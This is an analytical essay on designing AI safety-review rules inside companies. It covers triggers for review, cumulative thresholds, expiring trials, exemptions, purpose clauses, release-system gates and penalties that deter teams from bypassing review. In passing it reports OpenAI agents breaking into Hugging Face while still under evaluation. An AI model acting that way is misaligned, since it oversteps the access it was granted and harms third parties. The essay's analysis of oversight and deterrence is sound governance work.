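The rule "all major launches need safety review" lets a team argue about both "major" and "launches". Google defines a launch as new code that makes an externally visible change. This is better, because anyone can check whether users see something new. But Google wrote the definition to keep its services running. As a safety rule, it would miss internal use and changes that users can't see, such as giving a chatbot access to customers' files.

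A safety rule can base the need for review on who can use the model after the change, what the model can do, and what data it can reach, rather than on the change's label. For example, an assistant that can send email meets the same criterion whether the team calls the change a launch, an update or a beta on the release form.

Article 7 of the amended EU AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains a useful list of such questions. The European Commission must consider these criteria before it adds a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list. They include how many people use the system, whether it handles sensitive personal data, how independently it acts, whether a human can override it, and how easily somebody can reverse the result. The criteria are too vague for a release form, but a company could turn most of them into yes-or-no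 questions.

The Act's 2026 amendment also shows how to keep a harmless-sounding label from deciding whether a rule applies. AI that counts as a safety component can face strict duties. Article 6 excludes AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or user assistance and has no bearing on safety, so a manufacturer might describe the software that closes a lift's doors as a convenience feature. But the next paragraph makes any system a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

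Effect triggers create more work for reviewers, and some effects are hard to measure. A team can report a new permission on a form, but the company has to test a model to find out whether it has become better at cyberattacks, so it needs to run at least a quick automated test on every new version. The list of effects will also omit harms that nobody has thought of. The GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic apparently gave it no new permissions, data or users, so the questions above might not have triggered a review.

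### Adding up successive changes

A rule about change also has to specify what to compare the new version with. The ten small updates that together raised a model's cyberattack score by 34 percent escaped review because the team compared each one with the previous version.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy counted changes cumulatively. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had to do a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. Effective compute counts more efficient training methods as extra computing power. If a model received three successive upgrades of 60 percent each, the third would trigger an assessment (1.6^3 ≈ 4.1). The time limit covers improvements that are hard to express as compute, such as better tools.

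The interval was originally three months. In its account of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and said the delay gave staff time to improve the tests. It then clarified the interval, which it called ambiguous, and doubled it to six months, explaining that the shorter schedule had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. This explanation is reasonable, but a company that merely found the rule inconvenient would also lengthen the deadline soon after missing it. Six months is also long enough for a model to improve a great deal between evaluations.

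The current version of Anthropic's policy has no fixed multiple of compute. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Those earlier models are a good baseline, because small releases will eventually add up to a significant difference. But the policy doesn't quantify "significantly", and Anthropic makes the judgement. For a model used only by staff, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Staff may have been using it for weeks by then, so this requirement can't replace a review before internal use.

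Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This threshold does not apply to the original developer. The guidelines treat its later work on a model as part of the same model's life, so its duties continue whether or not it calls the result an update.

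Computing power is fairly easy to check but a poor measure of danger. Fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests while using a tiny fraction of the original compute. A company that borrows the one-third threshold should therefore also require review whenever a change weakens a safeguard. It should count successive modifications together, so that a team cannot avoid review by making two modifications of 20 percent each.

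### Experiments that end by themselves

An experiment should have lighter rules only while it stays within set limits. The AI Act treats what it calls testing in real-world conditions this way. The testing must be temporary, and it counts as a release unless the company meets all the Act's conditions. A looser definition in the same Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, and the definition itself sets no time limit or cap on users. A company that copied that wording could still call a tool a prototype after half its staff had used it for two years.

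The software can enforce the limits if engineers have to give every experimental flag an expiry date and a maximum number of users, which should count AI agents as well as people. The feature then switches off when the flag expires unless a reviewer extends it, so nobody has to notice that the trial has gone on too long. The drawback is that some useful trials will end early, and customers may lose a feature they had started to rely on.

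### Registering everything and reviewing a little

Google sometimes had up to 70 launches a week. A company launching at that pace would have about 3,600 a year, far too many to give each a full safety review, but it could register all of them. At two minutes per entry, this would take about 120 hours a year, and software could fill in much of the form. Google keeps configuration files in the same kind of system as its code, which records who changed what and when, so a changed setting can leave as clear a trail as new code.

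Reviewers can sample entries in the register, which also requires teams to write down their reasons before anything goes wrong. European lawmakers recently argued over whether these benefits justify the paperwork.

The AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, that normally count as high-risk. Under Article 6, a company can conclude that its own system is an exception. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, and it must fit one of four descriptions:

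- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it; or
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk under the Act. A program that sorts job applications profiles applicants if, for instance, it uses their personal data to predict how well they would do the job. Its maker then can't avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that the program only prepares a human's decision.

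A company that claims the exception must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service, show the assessment to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, on the grounds that it was a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk (quoted in Fernández Hernández, 2025, *Modificacion del RIA*). That reasoning assumes that companies have classified their systems correctly, which is what the authorities need the database to check.

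The final amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept the registration, which it called crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but removed two items from the form. Authorities can use the database to decide which systems to examine. They can fine a company that misclassifies its system to avoid the requirements or fails to correct a wrong classification in time. These rules for listed uses apply from December 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether companies will classify their systems honestly.

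### Exemptions that only reviewers can grant

The EU lets companies classify their own systems, presumably because regulators couldn't rule on every product first. A safety team inside one company has a much smaller job. In the earlier example, a company exempted 1,200 releases in a year. Spending ten minutes on each would take reviewers 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. They could reduce that time by exempting whole classes of harmless changes in advance, such as spelling corrections.

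A written exemption should name the version it covers and the facts that justify it, and it should lapse when those facts change. For example, reviewers might exempt an assistant because it can't send messages. If the team later lets it send them, the exemption ends without anyone having to remember to cancel it. Such a rule might have helped with the Boeing 737 MAX, where an official agreed to leave MCAS out of the flight manual without knowing that Boeing had just changed the system. If the agreement had listed the speeds at which MCAS could operate, Boeing's change would have voided it.

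This arrangement gives reviewers more power and more ways to cause delay. If they take three weeks to confirm that a change needs no review, teams will stop asking.

### Precise rules and broad standards

"Drive no faster than 60 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. A driver can follow the rule by checking the speedometer, but the rule allows 60 in thick fog. The standard covers fog, but a driver may not learn what "reasonable" means until a court decides. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two. Lawmakers work out the details of a rule in advance, whereas under a standard somebody works them out for each case. Rules therefore cost less when similar cases come up often, and standards cost less when cases are rare and varied.

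David Weisbach, a tax scholar, argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that a simple rule inevitably gets some unusual cases wrong, and that taxpayers seek out those cases until they become common. A team that learns that settings changes escape review will likewise make more settings changes. Adding a clause for each new trick makes the rule longer and gives teams more wording to exploit. Weisbach proposes keeping the rules simple and adding a broad standard against abuse.

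Tax law has long used such standards. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (US Supreme Court, 1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted valuable shares that belonged to her company. If the company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a second company, had the shares transferred to it, and dissolved it within days so that the shares passed to her. Formally, this was a corporate reorganisation, which the law taxed more lightly. The court accepted that she had followed the law's wording but ruled that the law was not meant to cover this kind of transaction, because the second company had no business purpose.

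The court also said her wish to pay less tax didn't matter. People may arrange their affairs to reduce their tax, so it judged what she had actually done. By the same test, a team may avoid a review by dropping automatic sending, but not by shipping it in two halves.

A purpose clause makes reviewers less predictable, and they could use it to block anything they dislike. Britain's General Anti-Abuse Rule, in force since 2013, limits the tax authority by covering only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and by requiring it to consult an independent panel before using the rule. A company could similarly require reviewers to give written reasons, and let the team appeal to somebody outside both groups. The clause should also mainly affect future work. If a team ships something in good faith that the wording didn't cover, it may have to submit the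 work for review afterwards, but it hasn't broken a rule.

Anthropic's policy shows the drawbacks of both approaches. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how the policy's first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic says a fixed list of controls for future models proved too rigid. It now asks what kind of argument a developer should be able to make about risk, but concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good one.

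Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to write. Readers of version 3.0 could take a doubling of the "rate of progress" to mean either that AI systems improve twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive. Anthropic clarified which it meant in April 2026, then revised the threshold again in July, when it admitted that the idea was hard to turn into a workable test. A broad standard is therefore a poor choice for the main trigger. Precise triggers should handle the hundreds of ordinary releases, and a purpose clause should cover the few they miss.

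### A release system that refuses unreviewed work, and a way past it

A rule is much harder to ignore if the release software enforces it. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to allow only approved software on employees' computers, require code review for production systems, and require more than one person to authorise access to model weights. The plans were meant to prevent theft and tampering, but the same technique works for safety review. Before a change goes live, the release software checks for an approval or exemption that matches the exact version. A team can't reuse last month's approval, because the new file has a different digital fingerprint.

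The check has to cover flags, permissions and internal access as well as new code. Even then, it can't verify that the form is accurate, and it does nothing about copies of a model on computers the company doesn't control.

It could also block an urgent repair. When OpenAI found that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, it changed the model's instructions that same night, and waiting for a review would not have helped users. An emergency path has to allow fixes like this without becoming the usual way to rush out a launch.

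The AI Act's rule on live facial recognition by police is a good model. Police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority before each use. In a justified emergency they can start first, but they must request permission within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results, which removes much of the benefit of inventing an emergency.

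An AI company can't always undo a launch cleanly. It should therefore limit the emergency path to changes that reduce a harm already under way, such as disabling a tool or restoring an approved version, and not use it to respond to a competitor's announcement.

### The rewritten rule

The weak rule was "all major launches need safety review". A stronger version might read as follows, though each company would have to choose its own numbers.

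*The purpose of this rule is to find out whether a model could seriously harm anyone before it has the chance.*

1. A team needs the safety team's approval before a change leaves an isolated test environment if, compared with the last version that the safety team fully reviewed, the model:
   - can take a new kind of action, such as sending messages, spending money or running code;
   - can reach a new kind of personal or confidential data;
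   - is available to a new group of people, including staff, or to ten times as many people or agents;
   - scores at least 5 percent higher on any test of dangerous capabilities; or
   - has lost a safeguard or has a weaker one.
2. Changes that belong to one plan count as one change. Every model in use gets a new review after six months of changes, however small.
3. After a short review, a team may try a change on up to 500 people for 30 days if it can undo the effects. The release system then switches the change off. Only a full review can extend or repeat the trial.
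4. The team registers every change and answers the questions in point 1.
5. Only the safety team grants exemptions. Each is in writing, gives its reasons, and lapses when they stop being true. The safety team may exempt a class of changes in advance if the release system can check that a change belongs to it.
6. The safety team may require review of a change that the wording misses if it carries a risk that the rule exists to catch. It must explain why in writing, and the team can appeal.
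7. The release system blocks any change without a matching approval or exemption.
8. In an emergency, the person in charge of the response may make a change that reduces harm. They must request a review within 24 hours and undo the change if the safety team refuses it.

Suppose a team trains last month's model for six more weeks on chemistry and registers the result as an "update". Under the weak rule, the team would decide this wasn't a major launch. Under the new rule, the release system detects that the model file has changed, whatever the team calls it, and requires the test results. If the chemistry score has risen by 12 percent, the model goes to review. If it has risen by 4 percent, the team needs an exemption, and a reviewer who reads "six weeks of chemistry training" can refuse it or use point 6. The team could still write "general improvements" instead. No scope rule can prevent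 a false description, so the reviewers also have to check a random sample of exemptions against what shipped.

Suppose a change is split into two projects. One lets a shopping assistant fill a customer's basket, and the other lets it use a saved payment card. Neither would sound major alone, but the new rule covers both because each gives the assistant a new kind of action, regardless of how many days of work it took. Reviewers might not connect the projects at first if they come from different teams with separate plans. But whoever reviews the payment project has to look at the assistant as it will be after the change, and by then it may already fill baskets.

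**An experimental project.** A team offers automatic email replies to all customers and calls them a beta. Under the weak rule, it's unclear whether a beta counts as a launch. Under the new one, the team can have 500 users for 30 days and then needs a full review. It can't start again with another 500, because point 3 also covers repeated trials. Google opened its "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro to all users of the Gemini app within days of releasing it, so this rule would have required a full review first.

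In August 2026, Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model, Model 2, to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A rule that covers only launches would not apply to such a model. Anthropic's own policy doesn't have this gap, since its Risk Reports must cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. The new rule would require approval before the first engineers outside the test environment used Model 2, because the rule counts staff as users and running code as an action.

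The new rule also catches some harmless work. A meeting summariser that gains access to calendars would need approval, although the worst it is likely to do is get a time wrong. Reviewers need a quick way to deal with such cases, or teams will soon resent the rule.

The rule would probably still have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, unless the six-month review happened to be due that week or a reviewer took the testers' unease seriously enough to use point 6. It also applies only after a model leaves its test environment, and a model can do damage before that. OpenAI's agents were still under evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, so training and testing need a separate rule.

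## Making review cheaper than avoiding it

A broad scope rule sends more work to the reviewers, and if they can't keep up, the longer queue gives teams a reason to avoid review. In the cost model, a team skips review when going through it is worse for the team than getting around it. A company can therefore prevent some bypasses by making review quicker and easier, without catching or punishing anyone. Google tried this for years and published an unusually frank account of the results.

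### Google's launch coordination engineers

In Google's early years, its engineering staff doubled every year, and new engineers launching products risked repeating their predecessors' mistakes. A few experienced engineers volunteered as advisers and wrote checklists for matters such as when to consult the legal department. Their "Launch Reviews" became common practice. Google reports that within two years the checklist had grown long and complex, and that inexperienced reliability staff were sometimes too cautious about change.

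In 2004 Google set up a small full-time team of launch coordination engineers to speed up launches and prevent outages. When a product team took shortcuts to launch sooner, the engineers told the people affected how likely a failure was. One engineer took 350 launches through the checklist in three and a half years, or about two a week. The coordination team averaged five people, so Google estimates that they handled over 1,500 launches in that time.

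The coordinators tried to keep the checklist short, since engineers were most likely to sidestep it when a deadline was close. At one point, adding a question required a vice president's approval. Later, each question needed a justification, ideally a past launch disaster. That rule alone could have produced the kind of list Sloss complained about, with a check for every old outage, but somebody also reviewed the list for obsolete items once or twice a year.

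Standard tools shortened the checklist further. It had long sections on rate limiting, which stops users from overloading a service with requests. Once Google had a shared system for this, one line telling teams to use it replaced those sections. By 2008, 30 percent of reviews were for low-risk launches, which needed only the almost trivial checklist.

Google's coordinators could shorten their own checklist, but that wasn't enough. Google admits that by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service at the company had become "a legend". It concluded that the remaining problems needed company-wide work on shared tools and automatic testing.

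Google doesn't report how many launches skipped review before or after 2004, so its experience shows that five people can review a lot of launches, but not that fewer teams avoided review. The coordinators were also looking mainly for outages, which product teams want to prevent too, whereas a safety reviewer may be looking for harm to strangers that would never affect the team.

### A limit that both sides share

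Google also changed what developers and operations staff argued about. *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the same book, explains that past a certain point, more reliability makes a service worse. The extra reliability slows down new features and raises costs, and users hardly notice it because their phone network fails more often than the service does. So Google accepts a certain amount of failure and lets developers decide how to use that allowance.

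O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* gives the example of a service with a target of 99.99 percent availability. The other 0.01 percent is its error budget, which the developers can spend on anything as long as they don't exceed it. Over a 90-day quarter, 0.01 percent is about 13 minutes. A launch that takes the whole service down for ten minutes uses up most of that. If the developers try the launch on 1 percent of users first, the same fault uses up only six seconds' worth. This gives the developers their own reason to release in small stages, and the operations staff have less reason to resist a launch while there is budget left.

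An error budget also gives developers no reason to relabel a launch as a flag flip, because an outage uses up the same number of minutes either way.

An error budget works badly for severe harm. No company can accept a set number of cases per quarter in which its model helps someone build a weapon, and nobody could count those cases reliably anyway. A safety team could use an error budget for mild, frequent mistakes that somebody can measure. For example, it might allow an email assistant to send one reply in 10,000 to the wrong person. Small changes would get a short review while the assistant stays under that limit, and every change would get a full review once it goes over. The product team shouldn't count the mistakes, because it would have an incentive to undercount them.

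Google's own engineers claim that error budgets resolve the conflict between the two sides, but this is testimony from people who like the system rather than a test of it.

### What surveys found about outside approval

Many companies require a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee outside the team) to approve significant software changes. DORA, a research group that is now part of Google Cloud, surveyed technology staff about this practice. Its *State of DevOps 2019* reports that respondents whose organisations required such approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that these organisations' changes failed less often. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

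These numbers can't support a strong case against review gates because of how DORA recruited respondents. It used email lists, social media and its sponsors' contacts, and asked people to pass the survey on. The sample was probably limited to people familiar with DevOps, an approach that brings software developers and operations staff together, and many of them may have already disliked approval boards.

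A bigger problem is that DORA counted speed as part of performance. It grouped respondents by how often they released software, how long a change took to go live, how fast they recovered from failures, and what share of changes failed. Outside approval almost by definition makes a change take longer to go live, so its link with low performance partly reflects that delay.

The result on failures is also only a correlation. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong. Organisations with approval boards may therefore have started out with more failures than those without, in which case a similar failure rate today could mean that the boards helped.

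DORA's data also supported the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which fail more often. This seems plausible, and it matters for safety review because a team that has to wait four weeks for each review will submit a month of changes together, which makes a dangerous one harder to spot.

Other research suggests that the problem is requiring approval for every change, not approval itself. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a strong correlation between effective change management and better availability, but none between availability and sending every change to a board regardless of risk. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Firms with well-established governance had more successful changes, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management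 review* (2021), though such firms may simply be better run.

DORA recommends replacing outside approval with automated tests and review by a colleague on the same team. This should work for faults that everyone on the team wants to find. The colleague's review doesn't work as a safety gate, though, because the colleague has the same deadline and the same hopes for the launch. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* gives practical advice that is more useful to a safety team, including flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny, measuring how long changes wait for approval, and making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency. A company with a process that fast would rarely need a separate emergency path, so teams would have one less way to avoid review.

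None of this research counted bypasses.

### What a safety team can change

The interviews about shadow security are the best evidence that waiting leads people to bypass review. Nobody seems to have published a count of bypasses before and after a company sped up its reviews.

Reviewers can answer sooner without reading any faster. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random for a single reviewer, and the average wait before a review begins is

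u / (1 − u) × the average length of a review

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. If a review takes a day and the reviewer is busy 95 percent of the time, teams wait an average of 19 working days. Suppose 30 percent of submissions are low-risk, as at Google, and a short form cuts the time for those by nine-tenths. This removes 27 percent of the work, so the reviewer is busy about 69 percent of the time and the wait falls to around two days. Real queues are messier, because teams tend to submit at the same busy times of year. But giving reviewers some slack will probably do more than telling them to hurry.

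The safety team should also promise to answer each review request by a set date. If it misses the date, the request should go to the reviewers' manager. It should not be approved automatically, because a team could then get a dangerous launch through by submitting it in the reviewers' busiest week.

Approval can be faster without being more lenient. Infection Control Today describes a hospital system that sent requests for restricted antibiotics straight to specialists' pagers and reminded the specialists about unanswered ones. Spending on the restricted drugs fell by 21 percent because doctors wrote fewer unnecessary prescriptions for them.

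From September 2019, Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis let doctors order up to 24 hours' supply of certain restricted drugs without prior approval. Hospital staff reviewed each order within a day, and only infectious disease specialists could prescribe a longer course. Doctors could have tried to get around this limit by placing a new 24-hour order every day, but *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process* (Smith, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) found no sign of this. None of the 43 orders that ended without a specialist taking over was repeated.

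But only 72 percent of those 43 orders met the hospital's criteria for appropriate use, compared with 100 percent when a specialist took over and 97 percent when a specialist placed the first order. The study covered just 149 orders and had no comparison group, so it can't show that doctors cheated more under the old system.

An AI company's equivalent would be a small trial that ends automatically. The company could accept the hospital's error rate only for changes it can undo, and it would need to schedule the full review before the trial ends. At the hospital, eight of the 34 patients whose treatment passed to a specialist had an interruption at the handover, and their next dose was typically about four hours late.

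Teams can also ask for advice before they have anything to submit. If the reviewers dislike the idea of an assistant that spends money without asking, the team can find this out in an hour instead of after six months of work, so it loses much less if the idea is refused. The reviewers also learn that the project exists, which makes it harder to hide later. Teams will be more willing to talk if the conversation doesn't count as a submission, but it shouldn't exempt them from review either, or a team that hears "sounds fine" in March may present this as approval in June. Some teams will also use the conversation to learn which wording avoids review. Google's launch reviews began as consulting sessions and became common, which suggests that engineers found them useful but isn't evidence that they reduced bypass.

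A safety specialist who works inside a product team will hear about its plans even earlier. DORA's 2019 report warns against keeping all the expertise in a central group, because the group becomes a bottleneck and its experts lose touch with the work. But the report is about how companies adopt new methods, and there seems to be no direct evidence on whether placing specialists in product teams makes those teams less likely to bypass review.

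Specialists may adopt the product team's aims, as may have happened to the Boeing employee who did certification work for the regulator and agreed to the plan for describing MCAS. Google's coordinators worked closely with product teams but belonged to the reliability organisation, which gave them an incentive to put reliability first. An AI company could likewise let the safety team decide its specialists' pay and promotion, and have someone other than the specialist rule on the product team's submissions. Moving specialists between teams would also help, but not every few months, since a new coordinator at Google needed about six months of training. Product teams will probably say they like their specialist, which is weak evidence of success because a specialist who never objects to anything will also be popular.

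Sharing the reviewers' tests with product teams can remove the wait altogether. A team that runs them may find a problem the same afternoon and fix it before submitting anything. Google similarly made its feature flag systems so robust, with automatic handling of failures and an immediate way to reverse each change, that most uses of them needed no coordinator. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes privacy controls at Meta that sit at the point where software gets access to data. A control there can apply whether a team calls its work a launch or an update. Faster answers and friendly advice make bypass less tempting, but these controls also make it harder.

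Teams may ignore a test they are free to skip. Hospitals have had this problem with software that advises doctors on antibiotics. In one study in the systematic review *The effectiveness of computerised decision support on antibiotic use in hospitals*, doctors used the software for 23 percent of antibiotic prescriptions in the first phase and 87 percent in the third. Six other studies found poor use. A company should therefore make its release system require the test results. It should also keep some tests private, because a team that sees every score in advance can pick the version of its model that stays just below the threshold for review.

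### Meta's automated risk review

Fast and slow reviews can both become formalities, in which reviewers approve a launch without thinking about it. In the Financial Conduct Authority's data, approval boards passed more than 90 percent of major changes, and some had never rejected any, although major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, since teams may fix problems before they submit. Safety teams can learn more by checking how often a review changed something, or by submitting a deliberately flawed launch to see whether the reviewers notice.

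In 2025 Meta began to automate most of its product risk reviews. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, cite internal documents that show the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of them. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements before launching. Previously, human assessors had to approve updates before they could reach billions of users. People would still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

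Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that human experts would still handle novel and complex issues. But the documents showed it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are hard to describe as low-risk.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, saw room to streamline the process but warned against pushing automation too far. Krieger said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy, and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety* adds that assessors need to understand who will use a product and whom it will affect, as well as how it works.

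In the cost model, an instant answer removes nearly all of the delay, so few teams would bother to skip the review. But the decision depends on the team's own answers to the questionnaire, and a team that wants to avoid scrutiny can describe its product as safer than it is. Coverage could reach 100 percent while the reviews catch less than before, and a safety team that measured only coverage would think it had succeeded.

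In October 2025 Meta reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. An internal memo attributed the cuts to the move away from "bespoke, manual reviews", according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. The following March, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. Protti writes that AI fills in key documents, looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code, and in most cases does a first pass, while experts double-check for accuracy. If the AI really examines the code, it should be harder to fool than a system based on a questionnaire.

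Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures for errors, for automated decisions that auditors reversed, or for launches that skipped review. It's also unclear whether the experts check every decision or only a sample. Protti runs the programme, and many of the critics are former employees or campaigners who haven't produced figures either. The new system is almost certainly faster, but outsiders can't tell whether it catches more problems or fewer.

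### Teams that expect a refusal

Faster review won't persuade a team that expects reviewers to reject its launch for good reasons. The executives behind Dragonfly apparently weren't worried about delays. For the team in the earlier example with a 25 percent chance of losing its $4 million launch, an instant answer would only cut the cost of review from $1.2 million to $1 million, still far more than the cost of a bypass.

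Reviewers can sometimes reduce this cost by offering a way to fix the problem. Suppose the team could make the launch safe for $300,000 in most of the cases where reviewers would have blocked it. The team now has a 5 percent chance of losing the launch and a 20 percent chance of paying for the repair. If reviewers answer instantly, review costs the team $260,000 (5 percent of $4 million plus 20 percent of $300,000). The company would then need to catch 24 percent of bypasses to deter this team, instead of 98 percent. So a reviewer who helps teams fix their launches may prevent more bypasses than one who only answers quickly. But some launches can't be fixed, and a reviewer who wants to be helpful may accept a repair that doesn't work.

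Quick review also helps safety teams deal with product teams that still avoid it. If most teams submit their work because doing so is easy, reviewers will have fewer unreviewed releases to investigate and more time for each. A team that skipped a two-day review can't plausibly blame the queue, so an investigator can go straight to asking what the team thought the reviewers would find.

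## Penalties, self-reporting and what to do when a bypass is found

Some teams will avoid even a two-day review. Harsher penalties may deter them, but a team with more to lose will also try harder not to get caught. The basic cost model leaves this out because it treats the chance of detection as fixed, so in that model a bigger penalty always makes a bypass less attractive.

### How a harsher penalty leads to more hiding

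Suppose a team chooses how much to spend on hiding a launch. The spending includes staff time on cover stories, and the cost of avoiding the usual systems and doing without written plans. If the team spends e, the chance of detection is

q = q0 × exp(−k e)

where q0 is the chance of detection with no hiding at all and k measures how well hiding works. If the penalty is S, a bypass costs the team

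e + q0 × exp(−k e) × S

The team keeps spending until another dollar of hiding saves only a dollar of expected penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives its cheapest choice:

e = ln(k q0 S) / k

This holds if k q0 S is greater than 1. Below that, hiding the bypass would raise the team's total cost, so the team doesn't hide it. At the amount of hiding that minimizes total cost, the chance of detection is 1/(kS) and the total cost of the bypass is (1 + ln(k q0 S)) / k.

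In this example, with money measured in units of $100,000, the company catches half of all unhidden bypasses (q0 = 0.5), the penalty is worth $1 million (S = 10), and each $100,000 spent on hiding a bypass cuts the chance of detection by 63 percent (k = 1).

| | Spending on hiding | Chance of detection | Total cost of a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $161,000 | 10% | $261,000 |
| Penalty doubled to $2 million | $230,000 | 5% | $330,000 |
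| Hiding half as effective (k = 0.5) | $183,000 | 20% | $383,000 |

Doubling the penalty from $1 million to $2 million raises the cost of a bypass by only $69,000, all of which the product team spends on hiding it. The safety team then detects 5 percent of bypasses instead of 10 percent, so the expected penalty stays at $100,000. Making hiding less effective raises the cost of a bypass by more and doubles the detection rate.

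In the earlier example, a four-week review cost the team $400,000, so the team would skip review in all three rows. The company could deter the team by raising only the penalty, to about $4 million, and would then catch one bypass in 40. It could deter the team equally well by keeping the original penalty and lowering k to about 0.46, and would then catch more than one in five. It could also cut the review to one week, which would lower the cost of review to $250,000, less than the cost of a bypass at the starting point.

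Several measures in earlier sections lower k. A team can't easily edit a deployment log that another department keeps, and a cover story is less useful if the release system compares permissions instead of relying on descriptions. Colleagues who feel free to report a bypass probably matter even more, because a team can't hide a launch from the people who worked on it.

A team can also reuse what it set up to hide a bypass. If the same arrangements conceal two launches, each with its own chance of detection and its own penalty, the total cost rises from $261,000 to $330,000. The second bypass therefore adds $69,000, and it would add the same amount if the penalty were ten times as high. A company that relies on severe penalties may have fewer teams that bypass review, but those teams have good reason to do it repeatedly.

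Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gave the classic economic argument for rare but heavy fines, which deter as well as frequent light ones and save on policing. Arun Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) showed that the highest possible fine is not necessarily best when offenders can spend money to avoid detection, because that spending is a waste. Jacob Nussim and Avraham Tabbach returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Avoidance* (2009).

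Nobody seems to have measured k for product teams, and the exponential curve is assumed for convenience. With a different curve, a harsher penalty might deter more or less than it does here. But some hiding is nearly always possible, so a company that raises its penalties should expect concealment to offset part of the deterrent effect.

### Certainty and severity

Daniel Nagin's review of crime research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), also found much more consistent evidence that the likelihood of getting caught deters people than that longer prison sentences do.

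Punishing every violation doesn't always work either. In Hawaii, judges began jailing probationers for a few days after every missed appointment or failed drug test, instead of overlooking many violations and then imposing a long sentence. A randomised trial by Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman (2009) found that 21 percent of these probationers were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47 percent under ordinary probation. But when Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016) tested the approach on about 1,500 people in four other places, it did not significantly reduce arrests.

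Engineers differ from probationers, and most have careers and reputations to protect, so even a small penalty may worry them. A small penalty is also one that managers will impose. Kirlappos and colleagues give the example of a company that couldn't carry out its threat of dismissal because it would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month.

For an ordinary bypass, the company could take the launch down, review it, and not count it towards anyone's targets. It should reserve much heavier penalties for falsifying a record or misleading an investigator, so that a team that has skipped review still has a reason not to lie about it.

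### Lighter penalties for teams that report themselves

A company can also encourage teams to report their own bypasses by reducing the penalty for those that do. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the basic argument in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If offenders who stay silent face a 10 percent chance of a $1 million penalty, they expect to lose $100,000. If the authorities charge slightly less than that to anyone who confesses, offenders are better off confessing. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, so deterrence hardly changes, and the authorities save the effort of finding the offenders who confess.

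At the starting point in the table, a team that has already hidden its launch also expects to lose $100,000, so it will confess only if the reduced penalty is lower than that. But a team that plans from the beginning to confess never pays for hiding. With a $100,000 penalty for confessing, the cost of a bypass falls from $261,000 to $100,000, and more teams will skip review.

The company could instead set the reduced penalty at $250,000. A team that is still deciding would then rather confess than hide, and deterrence would weaken only slightly. But teams with old, well-hidden bypasses would stay silent. To reach them, the company could offer a single amnesty when it introduces the scheme. Teams would have to believe there won't be another, or they would bypass review and wait for the next one.

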